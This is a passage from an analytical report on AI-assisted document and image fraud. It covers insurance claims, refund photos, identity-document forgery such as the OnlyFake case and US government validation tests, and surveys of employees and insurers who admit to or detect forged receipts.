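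An invented accident needs a date, a place and usually other people, and independent records can contradict each of these. An exaggerated claim needs far less invention. If a driver with a real £400 scratch edits the photo to show £1,400 of damage, the car, the date, the car park and the other driver's apology are all still genuine. Only an inspection of the car, or perhaps an earlier photo from a witness, could reveal the extra £1,000.

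For this reason, insurers probably catch a larger share of invented accidents than of exaggerated claims, so their records understate exaggeration. Even so, Aviva says exaggerated claims make up a growing share of the motor fraud it detects. The Montreal experiment used only fully synthetic forgeries, so it gives little indication of how many photos with edited dents get through.

### What prosecutions add

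Unlike insurers' counts of suspect claims, court cases prove that particular documents were false, but they come late. The table shows three British cases, based on police accounts and, for the last, Insurance Edge's *Jail Time For Insurance Fraudster Who Claimed 300K* (2026).

| What the person did | Value | Sentenced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 claims for damaged televisions, on policies bought in 2017–18 under false names | £31,590 paid | January 2024 | 12 months, suspended |
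| Over 100 small claims in nine names, 2018–19 | £24,000 claimed | August 2022 | 12 months in prison |
| Travel medical claims with false identities and fabricated documents, 2020–22 | Over £300,000 claimed | September 2026 | 4½ years in prison |

Sentencing came about three to five and a half years after the activity ended. At that pace, someone who submitted an AI forgery in early 2026 would be sentenced between 2029 and 2031. A shortage of convictions for AI-made claims is therefore almost no guide to how common such claims are now.

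All three frauds began before good image generators existed, and they show that a determined fraudster didn't need AI to make a profit. In the television case, insurers paid 26 of the 45 claims (58%), according to the City of London Police, whose fraud unit investigated. The payouts averaged about £700 across all 45 claims. Image models let more people attempt this kind of fraud, and a claimant who needs a photo of a broken television no longer has to break one.

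The City of London Police say an unusual pattern of claims exposed the man who used nine names, even though each claim was small. In another case, they found Lego on display in a man's living room after he had reported it stolen. His computer held fake invoices and identity documents in several names. Bank details linked him to a claim under another identity, and the Passport Office and the DVLA, Britain's driver-licensing agency, confirmed that the identity documents were fraudulent. The evidence in these accounts came from comparing claims, searching a house and asking issuers, rather than from spotting an odd typeface.

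In the best-documented case with false images, a man claimed £59,987 using a police report supposedly from Los Angeles, a false collision form, altered bank statements and photos of a damaged Range Rover that were later traced to their source. The title of Insurance Business' *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer* suggests that he blamed deepfakes, but he pleaded guilty in March 2025. AI seems to have been his excuse rather than a proven method. Such excuses may become more believable as forgeries improve, which gives insurers another reason to collect evidence from independent sources.

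Prosecutors may seldom need to prove that AI made a document. One defendant pleaded guilty to fraud by false representation, and a claim is false whether its author used a chatbot or altered a document by hand. Proving the method would usually require the person's device or help from the company that runs the generator. OpenAI told Fox Business that it has internal tools to verify whether its products created an image. There seem to be no published convictions yet for AI-made expense receipts, which employers can deal with by dismissing the employee.

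Penalties vary widely. The man with the false police report received a suspended two-year sentence and had to repay the full sum, pay £6,000 in costs and do 300 hours of unpaid work. The City of London Police describes another man who received £61,380 from 25 bogus claims and was also given a suspended two-year sentence in February 2025. He then made another false travel claim and went to prison, according to City of London Police's *Serial fraudster sentenced to two years in prison* (2026).

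Most claimants have little chance of receiving any sentence. In 2025, courts imposed a total of 37 years of prison and suspended sentences for fraud against Aviva and Direct Line brands, or about 18 hours for each of the 18,400 suspect claims detected that year. The comparison is rough because the sentences relate to earlier frauds, but it suggests that the main deterrent for an ordinary policyholder is losing the claim and future cover rather than going to prison.

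### Refund photos

The evidence on refund photos is the weakest in the record, although theory and the Montreal experiment both suggest that checks on these photos will fail first. No retailer seems to publish the share of its refund photos that are forged. Successful forgeries are hard to count because the shop's books show only a refund for a broken item. If a shop refunds 2% of its orders and forged photos add a tenth to that, the rate rises to 2.2%, but careless couriers or a bad batch of mugs could equally cause that increase.

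The evidence is mostly individual reports. In December 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to one titled "Scammers in China Are Using AI-Generated Images to Get Refunds" (comments on Schneier, 2025). One reader replied that Airbnb hosts were doing the same thing to guests. The OECD's log also records sellers on Vinted, a second-hand marketplace, who lost money to false refund claims.

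IBTimes UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026) reports that an Airbnb host asked for A$1,700 based on a photo of a toilet that the guest said was AI-generated. Airbnb later rejected the host's request, but that doesn't prove the photo was AI-generated. SAS describes an earlier case in which a rental company found that a host had used manipulated images to accuse a renter of causing thousands of dollars of damage.

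These disputes became public because the other party knew the facts and stood to lose money. The guest had used the bathroom, and the Vinted seller had packed the item. A shop's refund clerk has never seen the mug that a customer says arrived broken, and a $20 refund isn't worth the time to dispute. Public cases therefore come mainly from marketplaces and rentals, and almost none come from automated refunds, which are the easiest to exploit.

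A shop that did count its suspected fakes could undercount or overcount them. The general-purpose AI models in the Montreal test caught 5.9% of images from the strongest generator, so a shop relying on one might record about six of every 100 such forgeries it received. Staff who judged photos as the human participants did would overcount. Among 10,000 refund photos, 100 of them forged, they would catch about 65 forgeries and wrongly suspect about 3,540 genuine photos. The shop could then report about 3,600 suspected AI images, 36 times the true number.

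Sellers' complaints about suspicious photos need the same caution. A merchant who knows the product well may notice a crack that no real glaze would produce, which a study participant looking at a small picture could miss. But the photo is only a suspected forgery unless the merchant gets the item back or the buyer admits to faking it.

The prosecutions suggest that patterns of claims can reveal repeat offenders, as they did with the man with nine names. A shop can look for the same pattern in its customers' refund histories, but it will see less than an insurer that receives dozens of claims from one person, because a fraudster who asks 30 shops for one refund each looks like an unlucky customer to each shop.

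## Fraud records and cases: identity, address and income documents

A shop deciding on a $20 refund may see only one photo. "Know your customer" (KYC) rules require a bank that opens accounts online to establish who its customer is, so the bank usually runs several tests on a picture of an identity document. Records of identity fraud therefore show how well a convincing picture works when it isn't the only evidence.

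### What a remote identity check adds to the picture

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) divides the usual remote identity check into three parts. Document validation examines an image of the document. Face recognition compares the portrait on it with a selfie. Presentation attack detection looks for signs that the selfie shows a print or a mask instead of a live person. Some organisations also look up the applicant's details in a database.

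Document validation tests the data as well as the picture. Software can check whether the machine-readable text on a passport, or the barcode on many licences, follows the issuer's format and matches the printed name and date of birth. A generated card can pass these consistency checks because the forger's software can put the same false details in every field.

Face recognition protects people whose documents have been stolen, but it does much less against forged documents because the forger chooses the portrait. Fraudsters who put their own face beside another person's name will match the selfie and pass the test for a live person. L33tz's *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs* cites a report that the systems of ID.me, a US company that checks identities, missed several bogus accounts opened at about the same time with fake licences showing the suspect's own face in a curly wig.

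The selfie is still an obstacle for the forger, because it leaves the bank with a picture of the person who opened the account. A fraudster who won't show their face needs a fake video as well as a fake ID card.

A database look-up will expose an invented person because the issuer will have no record of them. But criminals sell stolen personal details cheaply, and a forgery that uses a real person's name, number and date of birth will match the record. The look-up can then reveal the wrong face only if the record includes the portrait.

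| Part of the check | Invented person, forger's own face | Real person's details, forger's own face |
|---|---|---|
| Data format and agreement | Can pass | Can pass |
| Appearance of the card | Depends on the software | Depends on the software |
| Face comparison and live selfie | Passes | Passes |
| Name and number in the issuer's record | Fails | Passes |
| Portrait in the issuer's record | Fails | Fails |

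### The OnlyFake case

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of identity documents that did not exist. Cox (2026) interviewed its Ukrainian creator, Yuriy Nazarenko, for *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media. Nazarenko began by editing scans by hand, and a single high-quality document could take a week. He then made templates, built a website that filled them in with each customer's details, and later added generative AI.

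OnlyFake customers could order images of US passports, Social Security cards, driving licences for all 50 states and passports for about 56 other countries, according to the press release *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They could choose whether the image looked like a scan or a photo of a card on a table. Cox reports that North Korean IT workers who hid their identities also used the site, so employers who hire remotely were probably among the victims.

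OnlyFake is better evidence that cheap pictures can beat identity checks than that AI made those pictures cheap. News coverage usually presents it as an AI case, and the site did advertise "neural networks", as 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* reported. But Nazarenko's account suggests that most of the reduction from a week to a few minutes came from templates and automation, and the prosecutors' press release doesn't mention AI. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* likewise found that such sites use AI only in a minor role.

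OnlyFake's listed price was $15. In the earlier illustration, a forger who spent $200 on a false ID expected a net gain of $600 from the bank account opened with it. If the ID had taken a week of skilled work at $30 an hour, it would have cost $1,200, and the forger would have expected to lose $400. Few fraudsters would have done that work for one account, but OnlyFake reused its templates and so spread the work over thousands of customers.

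When 404 Media tested OnlyFake, the site first made the reporter a convincing image of a California driving licence that seemed to lie on a carpet. The reporter then used another fake ID from the site to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a post on the industry blog Frank on Fraud, dates the test to February 2024 and says the ID used at OKX was a British passport that worked on the first attempt.

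One success shows that the check could fail, but not how often it did. It's also unclear which part failed. Biometric Update's *A big box retail version of synthetic ID has shaken some* reports that OKX said it was investigating, and that an executive at Jumio, which reportedly supplied some of the exchange's identity checks, blamed OKX's infrastructure. If the executive was right, better detection of forged images might not have helped.

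Australia's communications regulator fined the phone company Optus A$826,320 after scammers exploited a flaw in identity-checking software and took over customers' mobile services, according to *AI Fake IDs and the New KYC Risk* (2026) by Sumsub, which sells identity checks. Fines like this make an organisation bear some of the cost of harm to the people whose names fraudsters use, which gives it a reason to pay for better checks.

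OnlyFake's creator was sentenced more than two years after the 404 Media test. Undercover FBI agents bought five documents from the site in May and June 2024, and all of them arrived as advertised, according to Frank on Fraud. Romania extradited the creator, Nazarenko, in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty on 26 February 2026 to a conspiracy charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. He agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. In June 2026 a Manhattan judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

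### How many documents OnlyFake sold

Prosecutors said customers generated roughly 10,000 documents or more. At the full price of $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in $150,000, far less than the $1.2 million Nazarenko forfeited. If all of the forfeited money came from sales at that price, he sold 80,000.

The true number is at least 10,000, but it could be higher or lower than 80,000. OnlyFake gave discounts on bulk orders of up to 1,000 documents, and at an average price of $10, an income of $1.2 million would mean 120,000 sales. But the press release gives the site's takings only as "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Customers paid in cryptocurrency, so part of the $1.2 million may be a later rise in its value. Takings of $300,000 at the full price would mean 20,000 documents.

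The site also claimed it could generate up to 20,000 documents a day. It can't have been selling that many, because at full price it would have earned the whole $1.2 million in four days.

Closing OnlyFake seems to have done little to raise the price of a forgery. Cox describes copycats, some of which the FBI has shut down. According to Frank on Fraud, Resistant AI, which sells document-fraud detection, found that several similar services had larger template collections and more visitors than OnlyFake ever had. The press release announces no charges against OnlyFake's customers, the people the forger's formula describes. Punishing the seller affects them only if it makes false documents scarcer or makes buyers fear that the police will find their names in the seller's records.

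### AI's share of the false identity documents that companies catch

Sumsub reports that generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini made 2% of all the fake documents it detected in 2025, a figure that covers only six months. AppZen's figures for receipts, which are also shares of detected fraud, are much higher, at 14% for September 2025 and 70.8% for May 2026.

Some of the gap may be real. An employee who wants a fake receipt for a $32 lunch probably won't look for an underground seller when a chatbot is easy to use. Someone who plans to launder money has more reason to buy a specialist's template. The companies may also count differently. If a site like OnlyFake uses a template for the card and AI for a small part of the picture, Sumsub could reasonably class the result as a conventional fake.

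Software may also miss AI-made documents more often than other fakes, in which case the 2% would understate AI's share of all the fakes submitted. The table shows what that share would be if a company catches 90% of conventional fakes and 2% of the fakes it catches are AI-made.

| Share of AI-made fakes that the company catches | AI's share of all fakes submitted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% |
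| 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 48% |

On these assumptions, AI-made documents were a minority in 2025 unless the software missed almost all of them. It could have, since general-purpose AI models caught only 5.9% of images from the strongest generator in the Montreal experiment. But Sumsub's software also checks the selfie and the device, so it has more chances to catch a fraudster. The figure is also about a year old, and image generators change quickly.

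Official warnings confirm that criminals use AI to forge IDs, but not how often. According to Sumsub, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has told banks that criminals used generative AI to alter or create ID images and sometimes opened accounts with them. Companies' concerns don't reliably show how common this is either. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* cites a 2025 survey in India by the research firm Forrester and the credit bureau Experian, in which 69% of organisations considered their KYC systems inadequate against AI-generated documents. Experian sells identity checks, and an organisation can feel unprepared without having accepted a forgery.

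### A passport that nobody tested

The best-known AI passport was never put through a real check. In April 2025 Borys Musielak, a Polish investor, used ChatGPT to copy his own passport in five minutes. He wrote that most automated KYC systems would probably accept the copy. The Times of India then reported that it had passed basic checks at the financial companies Revolut and Binance. Musielak told L33tz that the newspaper had made this up. He said he had never tried the passport on any system and was sure it wouldn't pass a proper one.

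Musielak's two opinions are hard to reconcile, and neither is a test result. He also invests in a company that provides electronic identity, and he presented the passport as a reason to replace pictures with digital identity wallets. The episode is decent evidence of how much effort it takes to make a plausible passport, but not of how likely it is to be accepted.

According to L33tz, researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, defeated a video-based identity check called Video-Ident in 2022 and gained access to sensitive health records. Good image generators were not yet widely available, so even a live video check was vulnerable to older methods.

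Many systems don't require live capture of identity documents. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites in Italy, Germany, France and the UK, found that eight of 15 providers accepted identity documents. Five of the eight let users upload a stored image instead of taking a photo during the check. These providers may have chosen convenience because an age check has much less at stake than a bank account, but they gave up the protection of live capture.

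### The US government's tests

For identity documents, unlike receipts, a government has tested commercial products. The US Department of Homeland Security first did so in its RIVTD programme, which covered 12 document validation systems. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that their performance depended on the state that issued the licence and the phone that took the picture. The department recommended systems with error rates below 10%, and this became the limit in the federal identity standard.

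The department never published detailed results for the document systems. An official said that "the error rates were quite large" and that the department didn't want to help criminals by releasing them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025).

In 2025 the department ran a second programme, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), and this time published the results without the companies' names. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven document systems accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one kept both error rates within the limits. Microblink says in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that this system was its own, and gives the exact rates.

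The last column of the table applies each system's error rates to 10,000 applications, 100 of them forged.

| System | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Flags that are right at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 24% |
| System 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 59% |
| System 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% | Under 1% |

System 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents but more than 10% of forged ones, so a forger had a better chance of passing than an honest applicant. A bank that looked only at the system's high refusal rate might have thought it was strict.

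The choice between the other two depends on the cost of each type of error. System 5 would let through about 14 of the 100 forgeries and wrongly flag about 60 honest applicants. Microblink's would let through one and wrongly flag about 310. If an accepted forgery costs the bank $2,000 and a false reject costs $10 to sort out, Microblink's system is cheaper whenever more than about one application in 1,000 is forged. If each false reject instead costs $100 in lost business, System 5 is cheaper until about 1% of applications are forged.

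A forger overseas who does not fear punishment, pays $15 for the image and stands to gain $2,000 would earn about $261 per attempt on average against System 5. Against Microblink's system, the average is $2.60, before counting any time spent on the selfie and the application. A good document check can therefore make this fraud barely worth attempting, even when the forged image is cheap.

This is much better than the general-purpose AI models did on photographs of printed cards, where GPT-5 rejected 26.5% of genuine documents when false accepts were held to 10%. But the forgeries in RIVR came from a Homeland Security investigations lab, and testers photographed the documents with several kinds of phone, so the rates may not apply to a generated file that a forger uploads without having a card. Sources also differ on the genuine documents. Microblink counts more than 2,000 from 23 states and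 Washington, DC, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. If Biometric Update is correct, the results are weaker evidence about other states, given what the earlier test found.

### Faces, live people and honest applicants

In RIVR, the other parts of the remote check did better than checking whether the card was genuine, which is consistent with the theory about appearance checks. Ten of 16 systems that compared a selfie with the portrait on a document met the department's thresholds, and five met stricter goals.

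The department tested 18 systems for detecting a live person. Six were active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 were passive systems, which only analyse the image. Three of the active systems and one passive system kept false accepts low enough, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The successful passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average.

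If a document system accepts 0.88% of forged cards and a live check accepts 3.3% of false faces, about three attempts in 10,000 would beat both, provided that the fraudster must fake the face as well as the card and that the two errors are independent. A fraudster who uses their own face only has to beat the document system, so the chance stays at 0.88%.

For honest applicants, however, the errors accumulate. With rejection rates of 3.15% and 4.8%, about 7.8% would fail at least one stage if the failures were independent. Some would fail for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as an old phone or a licence from a small state.

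Commercial systems can do far worse. A preliminary study by the US General Services Administration tested five of them. One rejected more than half of the real people who presented their own documents, and only two performed equally well across demographic groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). By the definition used here, a system that rejects half of honest applicants has failed, even if it never accepts a forgery.

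Criminals can also attack live checks without a print or mask, by using software that replaces the camera's picture with a deepfake, a synthetic video of a person. This spares the forger the main risk of a selfie, which is leaving a record of their own face. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) describes a conference talk in which Eric Huber of TD Bank showed a video of such software getting past a cryptocurrency exchange's live check in five minutes. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on at least one exchange, but not how often it succeeds. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) predicts that attacks of this type will grow and advises identity-checking companies to invest in detecting them.

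### Bills, bank statements and payslips

A false utility bill or payslip faces almost none of these tests. It has no portrait to compare with a selfie, and a landlord who receives one by email rarely has a way to look it up, so checking it often means only reading it.

There is a market for such documents. David Maimon of SentiLink, which sells fraud detection to lenders, surveyed websites that sell false documents. In the talk *The Fake Document Economy*, Maimon reports that these sites openly advertise bank statements, utility bills and proof of income designed to get past identity checks. Maimon describes AI's role in the trade as growing, though the talk's summary gives no figure. Huber's presentation included Telegram advertisements for lessons in forging bank statements and utility bills, but gave no count of buyers.

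Advertisements are evidence of supply, but they can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how well the forgeries work. Some sellers may take the money and deliver nothing usable, while others may sell documents that pass so reliably that no victim ever complains. A seller's continued business suggests that some customers are satisfied, but it doesn't show whether those customers deceived a bank, a landlord or only a friend.

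In its alert on deepfakes, FinCEN warned that people with generative AI tools now need far less money and effort to make convincing synthetic content, American Banker reports. That supports the assumption that forging has become cheaper, but this alert, too, gives no count of the accounts criminals opened with a false bill.

Victims' own records would probably undercount these forgeries. A person who inflates a payslip to rent a flat usually applies in their own name and intends to pay. Suppose 100 tenants do so, 80 of them pay the rent, and the landlord looks closely at the papers of only five of the 20 who fall behind. The landlord's records would then show at most five of the 100 false payslips. False utility bills can also go unrecorded, because a bank that discovers a fraudster opened an account in somebody else's name may log the case as identity fraud and never mention the bill.

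AI's share of false bills and payslips is even harder to establish, and none of these accounts measures it. AppZen can check an image for signs that a chatbot made it, but editing a native PDF leaves few or none. Mismatched account numbers gave away some forgeries in the test with loan reviewers, but someone using ordinary software could make the same mistake. So a lender that catches a false payslip usually can't tell how it was made without a confession or access to the applicant's computer.

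Counting false payslips of every kind is more practical. A lender could choose approved applications at random and, with the applicants' consent, ask their employers to confirm the pay. On the earlier illustrative figures, checking every payslip with the employer pays for itself if more than 0.22% are false. If about 1,400 random payslips were all genuine, the lender could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.22%. At $10 each, the checks would cost about $14,000, which a large lender or tenant-screening company could afford. The result would also be useful to small landlords who can't afford the checks themselves.

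## Surveys of employees, claimants and insurers

Surveys that ask people whether they have forged a document could reveal some of the forgeries missing from fraud records. Companies that sell fraud detection or expense software paid for the most widely quoted of these surveys.

### Employees who say they forged receipts

Emburse sells expense software, including a tool that checks receipts. Its *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) reports that 40% of US employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt for a business expense. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) gives 29% for the UK and 34% for the two countries together. Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 "professionally employed" adults in each country online from 5 to 8 May 2026.

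In the US, 19% of respondents said they had invented a purchase, 15% said they had raised the price of a real one and 6% said they had replaced a lost receipt for a real purchase. These figures add up to exactly 40%, so respondents probably chose one answer each. Of the Americans who had made a fake receipt, 40% used an AI tool their employer paid for. This group is about 16% of the US sample, and some of them may have left a record of the forgery in their employer's account.

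Emburse doesn't publish the exact question or how Atomik found its respondents, or say whether they all claim expenses. If only half of the Americans did, 80% of those would have had to forge a receipt to produce the reported figure. Emburse also reports, oddly, that more Americans had used AI to invent or inflate a purchase (34%) than had ever passed off a personal purchase as a business one (27%), though the second trick is older and easier. The second question covered only people who did it because of their financial circumstances, so it may have missed others.

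### Admissions and catches

AppZen caught 745 employees with AI-made receipts at 174 companies in about 14 months. Chatbots have only been able to make convincing receipts for about that long, so the survey and AppZen's records cover roughly the same period. The table applies Emburse's 34% figure to those companies, using different assumed numbers of staff who claim expenses.

| Staff claiming expenses, per company | Forgers, if 34% have made a fake receipt | Share of forgers AppZen caught |
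|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,900 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 59,000 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 592,000 | 0.13% |

The gap looks smaller when counted in receipts rather than people. Suppose Emburse's figure is right that 34% of employees forge receipts, and each employee submits ten receipts a month. If each forger submits two fakes in 14 months, the average among those AppZen caught, about 0.5% of all receipts would be forged. That is between Expensify's figure of under 0.1% and the 1% that SAP Concur's software flagged. Checking every $100 receipt pays for itself once 2.2% are forged, which would take about nine fakes per forger over the same period. Random checks may therefore be enough even if Emburse's figure is right.

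### Why so many admit it and so few are caught

The simplest explanation is that most forgeries go undetected. Accounting Today's *How to tackle the rise of AI-generated receipts*, an opinion article that uses SAP Concur's figures, says SAP Concur's latest tools detected 18 times as many suspected AI-made receipts as earlier checks did. Either the earlier checks missed almost all of these forgeries or the new tools flag many genuine receipts. If undetected fraud explains most of the gap, checking receipts by appearance has already failed, and detection software has done little to fix that.

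Some reviewers may also notice a forgery and ignore it. In *Fraud and Shallowfakes* (2026) by Medius, a company that sells finance software, 87% of finance professionals said they had ignored a small claim they believed was fraudulent. Better software would change little in these cases unless managers also followed up on the claims it flagged.

The 6% who recreated lost receipts cost their employers nothing extra. Loose wording could account for part of the gap. The US release describes the 19% as people who invented a purchase, while Emburse's longer account describes them as people who claimed more than they spent. Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate* says British employees used AI to "generate or manipulate" receipts, which covers more than making fake ones. If some respondents only tidied up a photo of a genuine receipt, receipt checks have failed less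 often than the headline suggests.

The same problem affects surveys from bodies with less to sell. Cifas, a British non-profit fraud-prevention service, surveyed 2,000 employees of large UK companies in July 2025. Accounts of the survey differ on what its expenses fraud figure measures. Cifas' *A fifth of UK employees admit to ‘moonlighting’ for a competitor* (2025) says expenses fraud was the type people most commonly committed, at 24%. Cifas' *What Happens When Fraud Tempts UK Workers?* says 24% think it justifiable. Help Net Security's *Your coworker might be selling company logins, and thinks it’s fine* says about 24% knew someone who had done it in the past year. Only the first version is close to an admission, and the question asked about the respondent "or someone they knew".

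The respondents may be the biggest problem. Many online surveys are "opt-in", meaning people sign up to answer questions for rewards, and some answer without reading. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, describes a test of 11,114 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. Overall, 18% said yes to at least one of these questions.

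Emburse's survey may have had many bogus respondents, since it was online and sought a particular group. Mercer notes that people who want the reward may say yes to seem eligible. Emburse also reports that 9% of respondents had built their own AI tool for faking receipts, close to the share of Pew's respondents who said they had been to space. If 18% of Emburse's respondents were bogus and all of them admitted to faking a receipt, the rate among the rest would be 27% in the US and 13% in the UK. The stated margin of error of 3 points covers only the chance variation in a random sample.

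Bogus answers would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If they did explain it, the survey would not show whether receipt checks work. But even if only 5% of staff had really made a fake receipt, AppZen would have caught about one forger in 12 at companies where 1,000 people claim expenses.

Another explanation for the gap is that many small companies have no detection software, so forgeries there never enter records like AppZen's. If this explained most of the gap, receipt checks would have failed mainly at companies where a busy manager glances at each claim, and screening at large companies would work better than the table implies. But it can't explain the whole gap. If half of all professionals worked at companies with software and none of that half forged receipts, 68% of the other half would have to forge them to produce an average of 34%.

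Undetected fraud is probably a large part of the answer, because many forgeries also passed in the experiments and detector tests. But the 40% and 29% figures are too doubtful to use as the share of employees who forge receipts, and they don't measure the share of receipts that are forged.

### Surveys with less to sell

No academic or official survey seems to have asked employees whether they forge receipts with AI. The nearest comparisons are surveys about dishonesty in general. *The dishonest disposition and everyday economic criminality of the British public*, a peer-reviewed study led by David Shepherd at the University of Portsmouth, used a 2023 survey to estimate that 26% of UK adults commit at least one economic crime a year. In Cifas' *Fraud acceptance hits tipping point as half (50%) of UK adults say* (2026), 8% of respondents said they had committed first-party fraud, in which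 people give false information about themselves or a claim for gain.

| Survey | Sells fraud checks? | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emburse, 2026 | Yes | Faking a receipt with AI | 40% US, 29% UK |
| Cifas, 2025 | Non-profit, sells some services | Expenses fraud, by them or someone they know | 24% |
| University of Portsmouth, 2023 | No | Any economic crime in a year | 26% |
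| Cifas, 2026 | Non-profit, sells some services | First-party fraud | 8% |

On these figures, the share of British professionals who have faked a receipt with AI is higher than the share of British adults who commit any economic crime in a year. Professionals have more chances to claim expenses than most adults, but the 29% still looks high. It also looks high beside DSIT's *Public Engagement Survey*, a UK government survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which only 54% of the adults who used generative AI had used it for work. If Emburse's professionals were similar, the number who had faked a receipt with AI would be more than half the number who had ever used it in their jobs. This is only a rough test, because professionals probably use AI more than other adults do, and a person can fake a receipt on a private account.

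The unsponsored results also differ by a factor of three, so a survey's sponsor explains only part of its result, and the definition of fraud matters too. Cifas says its 8% hasn't changed since 2021, before good image generators existed, while the share of people who call such fraud reasonable has reached 50%. A sample of 2,000 could easily miss a change of one point, but the figure should have risen if easier forgery had drawn in large numbers of new people.

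Cifas found that retail non-delivery, or falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived, is among the most common types of fraud. The claim needs no photo, so some dishonest customers may have little use for a forged one.

In a spring 2025 *Survey* of 700 travel managers in seven markets by SAP Concur, another seller of expense software, 10% said they knew employees at their company were using AI to try to falsify expenses. In the UK, 3% did. A year later, SAP Concur's *Survey Shows AI Adoption in Business Travel Is Outpacing Governance* reported that 92% of finance chiefs thought it at least a bit likely that this was happening at their companies, against 66% of business travellers. It is easy to agree with this, because one forger among thousands of employees would make it true.

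### Claimants who would edit a photo

Verisk, which sells fraud analytics to insurers, surveyed 1,000 US consumers and 300 insurance claims professionals between December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). Of the consumers, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to make a small edit to a photo or document to strengthen a claim, even if it broke the insurer's rules. The figure was 55% for Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 12% for baby boomers.

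The 36% describes willingness, and Verisk doesn't report how many people had actually altered a claim. It also covers edits of very different kinds. Verisk asked separately which actions were acceptable:

| Edit to a claim photo or document | Consumers who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Adjusting brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see | 52% |
| Repairing a blurry photo to make damage visible | 41% |
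| Exaggerating the damage | 15% |
| Creating a photo of damage that never occurred | 13% |
| Altering the amount on an invoice or receipt | 11% |

Brightening a photo of a real dent doesn't make the claim false, so the 15% who accept exaggeration are a better guide to how many people might forge, though even that figure only reflects opinions about what is acceptable. On the earlier illustrative figures, sending an adjuster to every $1,000 car claim saves money only if more than 17% of claims are forged. The visits would clearly be worthwhile at a forgery rate of 36% but would narrowly lose money at 15%. The true rate is probably lower still, since many people who would tolerate exaggeration never do it.

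Half of consumers see nothing wrong with adjusting a photo's brightness, so many altered photos will come from people with genuine damage. An insurer that used software to look for any sign of editing, and treated every edit as fraud, would refuse some honest customers.

Figures on what people have done are lower than 36%. *The White Lie Effect*, from the British insurer Admiral, found that one person in eight admitted exaggerating a claim, by any method. Consumer Intelligence's *1 in 5 people admit to being willing to commit insurance fraud* found in June 2022 that 17% of 1,003 UK adults would make up or exaggerate a claim, or already had. That survey predates good image generators, yet its figure is close to Verisk's 15%, although the countries and questions differ. Image models may therefore have made few more people willing to cheat, while making it much easier for those who already were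 to produce a photo.

The generational difference also predates these tools. PQ Magazine's *What happened to our moral compass?* reports that in the Portsmouth study, 45% of people aged 18 to 25 had committed an economic crime, compared with 7% of those over 66. Bogus respondents may account for some of Verisk's gap, because they often claim to be young. In Mercer's survey, 10% of those who gave their age as 18 to 29 answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 7% of all respondents.

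Verisk also found that 41% of consumers knew someone who had used AI editing for financial gain, for example in insurance claims, returns or online sales. The share who had done it themselves could be much smaller, because many people can know the same forger. If 1% of people had done it and everyone knew 50 people well enough to hear about it, about 40% would know a forger.

Consumers may also overestimate the penalties. In the same survey, 60% expected legal action or criminal charges for altering a claim photo, although very few of the suspect claims that insurers detect reach court. That belief presumably deters some people, but it could weaken as they hear of others who were not punished.

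### What insurers believe they miss

In Verisk's survey, 66% of the claims professionals said that digital media fraud goes undetected often or very often. This is an impression, since nobody can count the forgeries they have missed, and the respondents also manage budgets for fraud detection. But it agrees with the experiments, and the respondents had little reason to make their own industry look careless.

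They were more positive about their own skills. While 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, only 32% were very confident about deepfakes. In the detector tests on documents, however, small edits were generally harder to detect than full synthesis. Staff may be confident about spotting edits because they have caught clumsy ones and don't know about the good ones they missed.

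Of the insurers surveyed, 65% used detection tools from outside vendors and 44% relied on manual review, though only half of that 44% reviewed every submission by hand. Asked about the main difficulties, 38% said the tools missed too many forgeries and 35% said they raised too many false alarms.

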